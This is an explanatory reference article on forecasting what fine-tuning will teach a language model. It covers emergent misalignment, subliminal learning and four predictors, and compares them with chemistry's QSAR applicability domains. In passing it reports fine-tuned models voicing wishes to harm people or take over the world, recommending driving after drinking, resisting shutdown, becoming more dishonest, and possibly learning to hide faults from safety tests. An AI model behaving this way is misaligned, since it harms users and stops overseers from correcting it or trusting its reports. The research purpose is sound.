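# When predictions of what fine-tuning will teach a model stop being trustworthy

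## What is predicted, and why the prediction can fail

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into an assistant, to specialise a model in a field such as tax law, or to change its tone. It can also change behaviour that has no visible connection with the examples. A before-training predictor forecasts such changes from the model and the data, without running the full training. Several have appeared since 2025, each tested on particular models, datasets and behaviours. Those results may not be a guide to new cases, which is easy to overlook because a predictor will return a number for any case.

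### Fine-tuning and the behaviour rate

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, which together give a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) after a given text. In supervised fine-tuning the data are pairs: a prompt x and the response y that the developer wants. Training lowers the loss

L(θ) = −E[log p_θ(y | x)],

which is the average, over the pairs, of the negative log-probability that a model with weights θ assigns to the written response. At each step an optimizer takes a small batch of pairs, computes how to shift the weights so that those responses become more probable, and shifts them by an amount that depends on the learning rate. Nothing in the formula refers to any behaviour except giving these responses to these prompts. Whatever else changes is a by-product.

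Full fine-tuning updates every weight in a model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and, for each weight matrix W that it adapts, trains two thin matrices B and A, so that the model computes with W + (α/r)·BA. Here r, the rank, is the inner dimension that B and A share, and α is a fixed scaling factor. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million weights, a rank of 16 leaves 131,072 numbers to train, less than 1% of the total. *Mass Producing Training Data With Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) uses LoRA at rank 16 and makes two passes through datasets of about 150 pairs. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes three passes, with LoRA at rank 64 in its preference experiments and full fine-tuning in its safety experiments. These choices, along with the optimizer, learning rate and random seed, make up the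 training recipe. The target model is the model about to be fine-tuned, and the candidate dataset is the data whose effect someone wants to predict.

Researchers measure the effect of fine-tuning by comparing a behaviour rate before and after it. They give the model a fixed set of test prompts, sample its answers and count how many show the behaviour. Another language model usually grades the answers against a written rubric. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), for example, scores each answer from 0 to 9 and counts anything below 3 as misaligned, meaning that it goes against what developers intend. In these tests, misaligned answers were mostly harmful or malicious. The open model OLMo 3 7B gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before fine-tuning. After training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, it gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time.

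A rate like this depends on the test as much as on the model. Ye and colleagues average a judge's scores of 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 over 75 to 96 prompts per behaviour. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 multiple-choice questions with one misaligned option each, then reduces the result to a yes or no on whether the rate rose significantly and by more than harmless fine-tuning would raise it. These are different quantities, so a forecast of one is not a forecast of the other. "Endpoint", a term borrowed from toxicology, here means the exact quantity predicted, including the test that measures it.

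### Why the data do not show the effect

Two discoveries in 2025 suggested that even a careful reader probably can't tell from a dataset what it would do to a model, which is why predictors are needed.

Betley and colleagues, in work later published in *Nature*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with Python code that contained undisclosed security holes. When asked about matters unrelated to code, the model sometimes said it wanted to harm people or take over the world, which models trained on secure code did not do. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's team picked out afterwards as interesting, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning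 on narrowly flawed data. The effect is real at least in GPT-4o, where Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it, as did an OpenAI team in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The OpenAI team also produced it by training on wrong advice about health, law and car maintenance.

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, the training data shows no visible sign of what it will teach, unlike insecure code, whose flaws someone who reads Python can see. In the procedure that *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes, researchers give a "teacher" model a hidden instruction such as "You love owls" and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same base model, on those numbers, and the student often starts naming owls when asked about animals. In *Why Ghost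 Outputs Teach* (2026), the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose "cat" in 3.1% of its answers before training, in 2.9% after training on an unbiased teacher's numbers, and in 91.1% after training on the numbers of a teacher with a hidden preference for cats. But the experiments in *Subliminal Steering* (2026) produced a meaningful transfer in only one of four models, so even someone who knew exactly how the data was made could not have predicted its effect on a given model.

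Both examples are somewhat exotic, but data that read like normal training material can also have side effects. Ye and colleagues found 6,575 such datasets with an automated search. One of them opens with advice on leftover chicken, taco seasoning and explaining to a child how to carry the one when adding. A small model trained on its 150 rows told a user who had drunk two glasses of wine that they could "definitely drive home".

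They then gave 64 of the datasets to machine-learning researchers and asked them to pick, from a list of eight, a behaviour that each would induce. Most datasets induce several, so a random guess was right half the time. The 21 participants who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time on the same sets, but this overstates its ability to predict. It picked the behaviour that the dataset was built for in 57% of trials, and most of its other correct answers were "resists shutdown", which two thirds of the datasets happened to induce. The participants would presumably do better on ordinary data, because the search favoured datasets that would mislead a reader.

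*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that a model gives more "evil" answers after training to test prompts that lie closer to the centre of the training data in the base model's internal representation. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averages −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This is good evidence that the generalization follows a pattern. But a rank correlation only orders the prompts within one trained model. It doesn't predict how evil the answers will be overall, which is what a developer deciding whether to train would most like to know.

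### What a forecast is for

Developers usually train a model first and check for problems afterwards. Ye and colleagues mention a recent case at Anthropic, where a dataset meant to teach business skills to Claude Opus 4.7 made the model more dishonest, which was discovered after release. Chen and colleagues point out that the usual remedies are slow and that one of them may backfire. Repeating safety training until the model passes the tests can fit the model to the tests, or even train it to hide the fault. A forecast would let developers change the data or the training recipe before training an unwanted model. Chen and colleagues see a particular need for forecasts where AI systems run fine-tuning experiments on their own, with no person there to notice a bad result.

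Forecasting saves little time on small runs. Wang, Xu and colleagues report that training Qwen3-14B on one of their datasets took 42 minutes on a single GPU, while their forecast took seven and a half. Someone with one small dataset and an hour to spare is probably better off training the model and testing it. Forecasting is much more useful when the run is large or there are hundreds of candidate datasets. But checking a predictor means carrying out the training it is supposed to replace, so researchers check predictors mostly on small runs, even though forecasts are most useful when checking them takes the most computation.

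### Three ways for a forecast to be wrong

Suppose a predictor gives the value f(c) for a case c, where a case is a target model, a candidate dataset and a recipe with only the random seed left open. Let Y_s(c) be the change in behaviour that someone measures after training with seed s. If the forecast does not depend on the seed, its expected squared error splits exactly into two parts:

E_s[(Y_s(c) − f(c))²] = Var_s[Y_s(c)] + (E_s[Y_s(c)] − f(c))².

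The variance is noise in the outcome, which no forecast can remove. The remaining term is the predictor's own error on c. A published accuracy is some average of such errors over the tested cases, so it is a guide to c only to the extent that c resembles those cases. A forecast can therefore fail because the outcome is noisy, because the predictor is poor, or because c is unlike the cases on which a good predictor was tested.

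**Noise in the outcome.** Repeating the same fine-tuning can change the result more than one might expect. Schreiber and Goldstein trained twelve open models on insecure code, with two seeds each. Two models became misaligned with both seeds, and three with only one. On a ten-point scale, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.99 points worse than its counterpart trained on secure code with one seed, and 2.06 points worse with the other. Only the second gap was statistically significant. Ye and colleagues retrained a model on 540 datasets from an extended version of their collection, all of which had already passed a strict test for their side effect, and 66% passed again. Some were bound to fail the second time, because the datasets had been selected for passing once. The scores from the two rounds also correlated at 0.96, so much of the disagreement probably comes from applying a pass-or-fail cutoff to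 scores close to it. Even so, a method that predicts pass or fail would look wrong on many of these datasets because of noise in the outcome, even if the method itself were sound.

Some predictors are inaccurate even on the kind of case their developers chose for testing them. Chen and colleagues asked leading language models whether a given fine-tuning run would produce a given failure. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a case where the failure appeared receives a higher forecast than a case where it did not, so 0.5 is chance. The models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. The method of Wang, Xu and colleagues, which feeds an average of the data's internal representations into the model before fine-tuning, has a more mixed record. On Qwen3-14B, it forecast that a preference for pandas would rise from 13.4% to 25.8%, and the actual figure after training was 30.0%. For Ronald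 Reagan, it forecast 22.0%, but the actual figure was 98.4%. For New York City, it forecast a rise from 75.8% to 83.0%, but the rate fell to 3.4%. The two changes it missed badly were by far the largest of the four in that experiment. Anyone can find errors of this kind in the published results.

**A good predictor can fail on a case unlike those it was tested on.** The rest of this report is about this failure. Chen and colleagues also built a better forecaster, which combines an AI reader's ratings of the dataset with simple background rates and reaches an AUROC of 0.801 on new models and datasets. Suppose a company plans full fine-tuning on 200,000 examples, and the forecaster gives a 12% probability of increased deception. Chen and colleagues used datasets of 1,000 examples, and they list larger datasets and full fine-tuning among the things that still need testing. Wang, Xu and colleagues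 likewise did not test mixtures of normal and biased data, which they expect to be harder. The 12% may be sound, but the AUROC of 0.801, though correct for the conditions tested, does not support it, and the company cannot tell this from the 12% alone. Retraining with new seeds will reveal noise, and the published tests will reveal a poor predictor. To recognise an unlike case, the company has to compare its plans with the validated conditions, meaning the models, datasets, behaviours and recipes on which somebody has checked the predictor against real outcomes. It also needs some idea of which differences matter.

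### A precedent in chemistry

Chemists have faced this problem for decades. A quantitative structure-activity relationship, or QSAR, is a statistical model that predicts a chemical's effect, such as its toxicity to fish, from numerical descriptors of its structure. Under the European Union's chemicals law, a company may, on certain conditions, submit a QSAR prediction in place of a laboratory test. Regulators therefore had to decide when to trust a prediction for an untested compound. One of their conditions is that the compound falls within the model's applicability domain, roughly the set of cases for which its outputs are reliable.

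The comparison between QSAR and fine-tuning is original to this reference, and no published work appears to apply QSAR's domain methods to forecasts of this kind. The comparison has several weaknesses. Chemists know how to describe a molecule's structure, but there is no agreed list of descriptors for a fine-tuning run, which combines a model, data and a recipe. Data are also scarce. The benchmark of Chen and colleagues contains over 5,000 forecasting questions, but they come from only 17 target models and 32 datasets, and no regulator would be persuaded by a QSAR built on 17 compounds. Finally, molecules are not usually chosen to fool the QSAR model, whereas Ye and colleagues have shown that a search can produce thousands of misleading datasets.

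## How the existing predictors work, and what each was tested on

Judging whether a new case is unlike the tested ones requires knowing a predictor's inputs and which training runs its developers tested it on. Both differ widely across four predictors that are used before training. Projection difference and Manipulating Data Features use a model's internal states. A group in Anthropic's fellowship programme trained a model to answer as it would after fine-tuning. TuneAhead is a regression on two dozen measurements of the planned run.

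### Projection difference

As a language model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. These lists are called hidden states, or activations, and researchers treat each one as a point in a high-dimensional space. A persona vector is a direction in that space that corresponds to a character trait such as flattery or malice. The idea comes from *Persona vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen (not the Chen of *Alignment Forecasting*) and colleagues at Anthropic and several other institutions.

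*Toward Steering LLM Personality*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, sets out how the team extracts a vector. Someone supplies the name of a trait and a short description. Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, writes pairs of opposite instructions, such as "You are an evil AI" and "You are a helpful AI", and 40 neutral questions. The target model answers each question ten times under each instruction. The researchers then average its hidden states at one layer over the answers that show the trait, do the same for the answers that don't, and subtract:

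v = mean h(answers with the trait) − mean h(answers without it).

The subtraction removes whatever the two sets of answers share, such as their language or sentence structure. To check that v affects behaviour, the team added it to the model's hidden states while the model was writing. Adding the "evil" vector made the model talk about unethical acts, and adding the sycophancy vector made it flatter the user.

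A forecast needs one more comparison. For each prompt xᵢ in the candidate dataset, the untrained model writes its own response y′ᵢ, and the researchers compare its hidden states on that response with its hidden states on the dataset's response yᵢ. The projection difference is

ΔP = (1/n) Σᵢ [h(xᵢ, yᵢ) − h(xᵢ, y′ᵢ)] · v/‖v‖,

where h is now the average over a response at the chosen layer. Multiplying by v/‖v‖, which is v scaled to length one, keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the trait.

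Comparing the data with the model's own responses makes sense because fine-tuning changes a model most where the two differ. The same dataset full of compliments should change a blunt model more than one that already flatters users, and ΔP is accordingly larger for the blunt model.

ΔP is measured in the units of hidden states, not as a rate of behaviour, so a value of 3 can't be interpreted until someone has fine-tuned the model on several datasets and seen how the trait rises with ΔP. The team did this with eight datasets on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GPT-4.1-mini scored how strongly the models' answers showed evil, sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts). Models trained on a dataset of mistaken answers to maths questions showed all three traits. Across the datasets, the trait increased more when ΔP was higher.

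A model's trait scores also correlated strongly with how far fine-tuning had moved it along the persona vector. This is good evidence that the vectors capture something real, but it isn't evidence that they can predict the effects of fine-tuning, because measuring the movement requires the fine-tuned model.

Even the correlation with ΔP is easier to achieve than it may look, because the team built datasets to induce these traits and compared them with harmless versions, such as correct answers to medical questions. A fairly crude measure could separate such different datasets. A developer choosing between two ordinary datasets needs a measure that can detect small differences.

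One experiment used ordinary data from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. The team fine-tuned models separately on samples with high projection difference, samples with low projection difference, and random samples. The high samples produced more of the trait than the random ones, and the low samples usually produced less. The pattern held even after a language model had removed the samples that openly showed the trait. Some of the remaining samples were not obviously bad to a human reader, such as replies to vague questions, which promoted hallucination, and requests for romantic roleplay, which activated the sycophancy vector. This is the best evidence that projection difference works on data nobody designed to corrupt a model. But selecting from the extremes of a very large collection makes prediction easier here too.

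A bigger limitation is that someone has to think of the trait in advance. The team worked mainly on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, with some experiments on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. A model fine-tuned on Ye and colleagues' dataset that begins with leftover chicken ends up approving of driving after drinking wine. Predicting this would probably require a vector for reckless advice, and few people would think of making one after reading about taco seasoning in the data.

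Using projection difference outside the tested cases requires assuming that training still pushes the model along v and that the trait still rises with ΔP at the same rate. Neither assumption is obvious. The vector comes from asking the model to play a role before fine-tuning, and the team acknowledges that it is unclear why the same direction should predict what fine-tuning does. Among the variants, *Concept Influence* (2026) combines such vectors with gradient-based estimates of each training example's influence, and *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* uses the distance between test prompts and training data.

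### Manipulating Data Features

Wang and colleagues do without a vector for a named trait. They run the examples in the candidate dataset through the untrained model, take the hidden state at the last token of each, and average these separately for every layer l:

mₗ = (1/n) Σᵢ hₗ(xᵢ).

Then they put the test prompts to the untrained model and, while it answers, add the average to its hidden states at every layer:

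aₗ → aₗ + α·mₗ.

The number α sets the strength of the push. The forecast is the rate at which these altered answers show the behaviour. The idea is that data which would teach a model to love pandas already leave a faint trace of pandas in its hidden states, and that adding enough of this trace makes the model show the preference.

The result is already a behaviour rate, which is an advantage over projection difference. But the method subtracts nothing from mₗ, so mₗ contains everything the examples have in common, including their language and format, even if the model would have written that way on its own. The method also needs access to hidden states, so Chen and colleagues couldn't run it on the proprietary models in their benchmark. Their own forecaster, which relies on an AI reader, works on those models too.

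Wang and colleagues tested two endpoints. For preferences, they used data of the subliminal-learning kind, with every visible reference to the preferred thing filtered out, and counted how often the trained model named it as its favourite. For safety, they used ordinary instructions and computer code, and measured how often 200 attack prompts drew an unsafe answer. These are the results on Qwen3-14B, in per cent:

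| Candidate dataset | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden preference for pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| Hidden preference for the UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Hidden preference for Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| Hidden preference for New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |
| Instructions that touch on safety | 40.75 | 47.25 | 41.85 |
| Instructions that don't touch on safety | 40.75 | 52.10 | 44.85 |
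| Secure code | 40.75 | 45.05 | 47.85 |
| Insecure code | 40.75 | 44.85 | 45.40 |

The method predicts the right direction of change in seven of the eight rows, but it predicts the size of the change much less well. On the four preferences, its forecasts miss by 40.5 percentage points on average, compared with 46 for a forecast of no change. On the four safety datasets, the average misses are 4.0 points for the method and 4.2 for a forecast of no change. The method also ranks both instruction datasets as more harmful than both code datasets, but training showed the opposite.

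Wang and colleagues also trained the model on a control dataset with no hidden preference, and the rate of New York answers still fell, from 75.8% to 0.8%. So the hidden preference probably had little to do with the fall. Something about fine-tuning on this sort of data, which includes very short answers to very short requests, made the model almost stop answering "New York". The hidden preference may even have raised the rate slightly, since the rate was 3.4% after training on the data that contained it.

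Their study of the mechanism fits this reading. They compared hidden states on the New York data and on the control data, and found that the New York data raised the probability of the words "New York City" in both Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12b-it. The increase grew towards the end of the text. The trace that the method relies on was present in Qwen3-14B, but the forecast still failed, apparently because training had another, much larger effect that the trace doesn't reflect.

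For Reagan, the highest rate Wang and colleagues obtained was 21.4%, far below the 98.4% that training produced. They tried values of α from −3 to 3, with averages taken over 4 to 256 examples. At around α = 3 the altered model starts to produce repetitive nonsense and the rate drops again, so increasing α could not close the gap. The forecast was also too low on the larger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, where it was 23.2% for pandas and the actual rate was 63.4%.

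In the Reagan experiment, the amount of data also hardly affects the forecast. At α = 2, averaging over four examples gives 17.6%, and so does averaging over 256. Wang and colleagues rightly count this as a gain in efficiency. But the real model trained on 8,747 examples, and it would presumably have changed far less after training on four.

### Why choosing α afterwards weakens the test

Wang and colleagues did not fix α before making their forecasts. They searched between 0 and 8 in each case and reported the best result. Their appendix explains that they wanted the largest α at which the model still wrote coherently, while showing as much of the behaviour as possible. If r(α) is the rate measured at strength α, the forecast is then roughly

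f = max r(α), over 0 ≤ α ≤ 8 where the output is still coherent.

At α = 0 nothing has been added, so r(0) is the rate before training, and f cannot be lower than r(0). Used this way, the method could not have forecast the fall in New York, whatever the data contained. The seven correct directions are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the forecast was a rise in all eight rows and seven of the eight rates happened to rise.

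Noise adds to the problem because each r(α) comes from a limited sample of answers. The highest of several will tend to lie above the rate before training even if mₗ has nothing to do with the behaviour. The natural control is to run the same search with a random vector. Wang and colleagues tried random vectors and report a rate of 1.7% for pandas, but they cannot have used the same search, because it includes α = 0, which alone would have given 13.4%.

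The choice of α also changes the forecast by more than some of the effects the method is supposed to predict. For instructions that don't touch on safety, the forecast is 46.9% at α = 1, 52.1% at α = 2 and 1.1% at α = 3. Training raised the true rate by only 4.1 points, less than the 5.2-point gap between the forecasts at α = 1 and α = 2. For instructions that do touch on safety, subtracting the average (α = −2) gave 48.0% unsafe answers, slightly more than the 47.25% from adding it (α = 2). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the average points towards unsafe behaviour.

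Wang and colleagues do not appear to have picked α to match the outcomes, since α = 1 would have come closer to the truth on both instruction datasets than the value they reported. Their rule seems to have favoured the highest forecast over the most accurate one. But it requires someone to judge when the outputs stop being coherent, and a user with a new dataset may judge differently. Wang and colleagues also count a forecast as unsuccessful, and report it as 0, if it differs from the untrained rate by less than a threshold, which varies with the model and the task.

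A better test would choose α on some datasets, freeze it, and use it to forecast others. But Wang and colleagues say that the right α depends on both the model and the task, so each new combination would need some real training runs to set it. Without those runs, anyone who uses the method on a new case has to assume that an old α still works. They also have to assume that adding a constant to the hidden states has roughly the same effect as training the weights, and the New York result shows that this can be badly wrong.

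### A model that predicts its own generalization

Another method is to ask the target model itself for the prediction. Models are bad at this without special training. When Chen and colleagues had target models forecast their own failures, the AUROC was 0.448, slightly worse than chance. Putting samples of the training data in the prompt and observing how the model behaves doesn't work either. For example, fine-tuning on insecure code can cause emergent misalignment, but including the same code in a prompt does not.

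Tianyi Qiu and others in the Anthropic Fellows Program tried to train a model to read samples from a dataset and answer as if it had been fine-tuned on them. They first fine-tuned a copy of the model on slightly bad advice in one domain, such as careers, and recorded how it answered questions from another, such as finance. Asked how much to invest, for example, the copy might recommend putting everything into the stock market. They then trained the original model on many pairs of prompts and answers, where each prompt contained a few of the career examples and a finance question, and the answer was the one the copy had given.

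Qiu's team split 100 domains of advice in half. They paired each of the first 50 as a training domain with each of the same 50 as a question domain, and trained the predictor on the resulting 2,500 pairs. They tested it on pairs in which the training domain, the question domain, or both were new. A language model graded the predicted and real answers for evilness from 0 to 100, and the error was the root-mean-square difference between the two grades.

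The baselines are well chosen. One shuffles all the real answers in a question domain among the fine-tuned models, so it reflects how evil the answers in a domain such as finance tend to be, but not what a particular model was trained on. Another keeps the training domain and shuffles the questions. A predictor that can't beat both has learned little about how the training data and the question interact.

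The trained predictor beat both baselines on all three sets of new pairs with Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion parameters, but lost to both with the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B-Base. Much of that failure was miscalibration, since the predicted grades were spread differently from the real ones. When measured by correlation, which ignores such differences, the smaller model beat the baseline that keeps the training domain but still lost to the one that keeps the question domain.

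The results don't really show that self-prediction starts to work somewhere between 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. In the smaller model, the baseline that ignores the training domain was nearly perfect, which means it made almost no difference which advice the model had been trained on. Self-prediction therefore had little to detect, and its failure there is weak evidence about the method.

The success at 4 billion parameters also calls for caution, because the new domains covered different topics but all contained the same kind of slightly evil advice, and the model responded to it in a similar way. Qiu's team points out that anyone who has seen a few cases of emergent misalignment could extend the pattern to another topic, and that it is unclear whether the predictor would predict better than a person.

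They therefore tried data on trivial beliefs and preferences, such as how to apologise or how many books to read in a year, where the connection is harder to guess. The method did well on Qwen3-14B, though many of the effects were still fairly easy to guess. For example, a model that learns to give artist as its dream job also gives creative activities as its way of coping with stress. In a less obvious case, a model that learned to call Polish cities by their former German names, such as Danzig, then named Poland as the country that suffers most from aggression and Germany as an aggressor. The predictor, which had been trained on quite different domains, predicted Belgium and Montenegro.

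The team also wanted to test the method on surprising generalization, but couldn't produce any in models of up to 14 billion parameters. They tried nine published cases, datasets that hint at a historical figure without naming one, datasets with broad political personas, and others. They suspect that the models were too small, because the published cases came from much larger ones. The method is therefore untested on the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

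Outside the tested domains, the method depends on a handful of examples representing the whole dataset, and on the new data generalizing in a way the predictor has already encountered. Qiu's team adds that the data should resemble something in the model's original training, and that fine-tuning should not change the model too much. The random-looking numbers used in subliminal learning might well not resemble anything in that training. Using a different target model would mean repeating the procedure, including fine-tuning a copy for every domain.

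### TuneAhead

*TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts how well a model will perform a task after fine-tuning. It describes each planned run by 24 numbers and fits a regression to the results of past runs. It is the closest of the four predictors in form to a QSAR, with the 24 numbers as descriptors and a training run in place of a molecule.

Fourteen of the numbers come from the dataset, including its size, the length of its examples, the share of near-duplicates, the variety of its vocabulary, and how improbable the text is under the model before fine-tuning. The other ten come from a probe of 100 training steps with the planned settings. During the probe, Luo and colleagues record how quickly and smoothly the loss falls, whether successive updates point in the same direction, how far the weights move, and how much the loss rises when they disturb the weights slightly.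 They began with more than 50 candidates and kept those that proved useful, without looking at the runs reserved for the final test. The regression is LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

The probe is real training, so TuneAhead barely counts as a before-training predictor. Luo and colleagues estimate that the probe amounts to about 4.3% of a full run, but the share varies with the dataset. With their smallest datasets (500 examples) and largest batches (32 examples), the probe's 100 steps make more than six passes through the data, by which point much of the training may already be over.

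The main experiment used over 1,300 LoRA runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The outcome to be predicted was accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, averaged over three random seeds to remove much of the noise. On 370 held-out runs, the root-mean-square error was 1.47 percentage points, and 95.1% of predictions fell within 3 points of the true score. The best rival method, which predicts from the scores of smaller models, had an error of 2.11 points. Using only the dataset numbers gave an error of 3.50 points, and using only the probe gave 3.38, so the two evidently contain different information.

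Many of the runs damaged the model, and only 38.2% of the reserved runs ended above 55% accuracy. For one run, TuneAhead predicted 21.2% and the actual score was 20.2%. Its breakdown of that prediction pointed to unstable training and to data full of duplicates and outliers. Luo and colleagues then lowered the learning rate, adjusted the optimizer and cleaned the data, and the score rose to 48.7%.

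This predictor is by far the most accurate of the four, but it was tested under a narrow set of conditions. Luo and colleagues built their datasets from public instruction collections, such as Alpaca and Dolly, and from synthetic examples modelled on them. They created variants by taking samples of different sizes, selecting topics, and corrupting up to 20% of the labels. They then split the runs at random into training and test sets, so a test run might use one noisy version of Alpaca when the predictor had already seen several others. The error of 1.47 points is therefore good evidence of the predictor's accuracy on new variants of familiar collections, but much weaker evidence of its accuracy on datasets from other sources.

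Luo and colleagues built new predictors for other target models. The error was 5.02 points on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 400 runs, and 3.75 points on Qwen2-0.5B, with 450. They attribute the larger errors to the smaller number of runs, and say a fitted predictor should not be expected to work unchanged on a very different model. They also predicted results on other tasks for the original model. The error was 2.17 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. On a summarising task, TuneAhead beat the best competing method by only 0.07 points.

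The validated training recipe is less clear. All the runs used LoRA, with batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. The appendix lists learning rates of 1, 2 and 3 × 10⁻⁵, but breaks down the results for 2 and 3 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the corresponding listed rates. This may be only a slip, but users can't tell which range the accuracy figures apply to, which makes it harder to judge whether a planned run resembles the tested ones.

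MMLU accuracy also doesn't measure side effects, and Luo and colleagues warn against treating TuneAhead as a safety filter. In principle, someone could refit it to predict the rate of misaligned answers, but the present descriptors might not be enough. Secure and insecure code can be nearly the same in length, vocabulary and repetition, so most of the dataset descriptors would barely distinguish them. The probe might do better, but nobody seems to have tested this.

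### The validated conditions side by side

All the models in these tests are open, and the largest target model has 32 billion parameters. The predictors also differ in how much of the training recipe they take into account. Projection difference gives the same forecast whether the developer plans one pass through the data or ten, and so does Manipulating Data Features once α is fixed. The self-prediction model learned from the results of the recipe its developers used and can't adjust for another. Only TuneAhead's forecast changes with the learning rate, because its probe uses the planned settings.

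The last column of the table lists what a user must assume to apply each predictor to a case the other columns don't cover.

| Predictor | Target models | Candidate datasets | Endpoint | Training recipe | Assumption outside these conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection difference | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Eight datasets, including some built to induce the traits; selected samples of real conversations | A judge's score for evil, sycophancy or hallucination | Supervised fine-tuning | Training pushes the model along the direction found by prompting, and the trait rises with ΔP at the same rate |
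| Manipulating Data Features | Qwen3-14B; preferences also on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12b-it | Unmixed data with a hidden preference; ordinary instructions; secure and insecure code | Rate of naming the preferred thing; rate of unsafe answers to attack prompts | Three passes at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵; LoRA for preferences, full fine-tuning for safety | Adding the data's average hidden state imitates training, and a suitable α is known in advance |
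| Self-prediction | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base for advice; Qwen3-14B for trivia | 100 domains of slightly bad advice; trivial beliefs and preferences | A judge's evilness grade, or the preference expressed, in another domain | Supervised fine-tuning | A few examples represent the whole dataset, and it generalizes in a way the predictor has already met |
| TuneAhead | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct; separate predictors for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-0.5B | Variants of public instruction collections, mostly 500 to 25,000 examples | MMLU accuracy; also TruthfulQA and summarising | LoRA, batches of 8 to 32, a few learning rates | The 24 numbers relate to the final score in the same way as in the earlier runs |

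## The applicability domain and how its boundary is drawn

A planned fine-tuning run almost never exactly matches a tested one. A predictor tested on models with 7 and 14 billion parameters will probably work at 10 billion, but may not at 400 billion. Chemists likewise have to decide whether to trust a QSAR for each untested compound, and regulators have settled how to tell whether a QSAR applies and what a chemist should report about it. Most of this guidance carries over to fine-tuning.

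### The OECD principles

In November 2004 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which coordinates rules on chemical testing among industrialised countries, adopted five principles for QSARs. Its *Guidance Document on the Validation of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2007) explains them. Anyone who wants a regulator to consider a QSAR should supply a defined endpoint, an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, measures of how well the model fits and predicts, and an account of the mechanism if there is one. The principles set no minimum scores, and each country's authorities decide what is good enough.

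One QSAR in the guidance consists of a single line:

log LC50 = −0.723 log Kow − 2.159.

LC50 is the concentration of a chemical that kills half the fish in a test. Kow measures how much more readily the chemical dissolves in octanol, an oily alcohol, than in water. The line comes from data on 86 chemicals and the fathead minnow, a small freshwater fish. The endpoint, algorithm and mechanism are all clear. These chemicals act roughly like anaesthetics, and the more readily they dissolve in fat, the less it takes to kill the fish.

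A defined endpoint matters in chemistry because two laboratory protocols can give different values for what looks like the same effect. Misalignment rates also depend on the test, so a forecast of "misalignment" after fine-tuning means little unless it names the test prompts, the judge, the rubric and any cutoff. According to the OECD guidance, all the data behind a QSAR should ideally come from one protocol, but this is rarely feasible. Consistent testing is easier for researchers who fine-tune open models, because they can keep the trained weights and run the same test on all of them later.

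An unambiguous algorithm gives the same forecast to anyone who starts from the same inputs. Manipulating Data Features doesn't quite meet this standard, because its users choose α partly by judging when the altered answers stop being coherent. Chen and colleagues' forecaster relies on an AI reader's ratings, so the exact version of the reader is part of the algorithm. If the reader is a commercial model, nobody can repeat the forecast once the provider withdraws that version.

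According to the guidance, the measures of fit and prediction, including tests on held-out cases, are meaningful only for chemicals inside the domain. TuneAhead's error figure of 1.47 points is likewise incomplete without a description of the runs it applies to.

According to the guidance, a QSAR whose domain rests on a known mechanism may predict reliably beyond the range of its training data. Among the fine-tuning predictors, projection difference comes closest to having such a mechanism, but its developers can't explain why it should predict the effect of training, so this is a weak reason to trust it on models where it hasn't been tested.

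The developers of these predictors mostly describe the applicability domain through warnings, such as not to use a fitted TuneAhead on a very different model. The advice is sensible, but users can't tell from it whether a particular model is too different. Chemists don't always define the domain either. A review of quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) models for predicting thyroid hormone disruption found that 32 of them, about 37%, had no explicit domain, two decades after the OECD asked for one.

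### Judging a single forecast

A good QSAR can still make a bad prediction. After some experience of this, regulators added principles for judging individual predictions in the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023). The input should be correct, the substance should lie within the domain, the prediction should be reliable, and the result should suit the decision. Hanser (2018), in *Applicability Domain*, a set of slides from a software developer in the field, shows why the model's overall accuracy isn't enough. An accuracy of 83% may be fine for screening a million compounds, but a risk assessment concerns one compound, for which the average could be far off. Similarly, a forecaster that is usually right is good enough for ranking hundreds of candidate datasets, but someone about to start a single expensive run needs to know whether the forecast for that run is reliable.

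The correct inputs to a fine-tuning forecast are the exact version of the target model, the data in the form that training will use, and the planned recipe. A team can easily get this wrong. For example, if it filters the dataset after making the forecast, the forecast is based on different data from what the model will be trained on.

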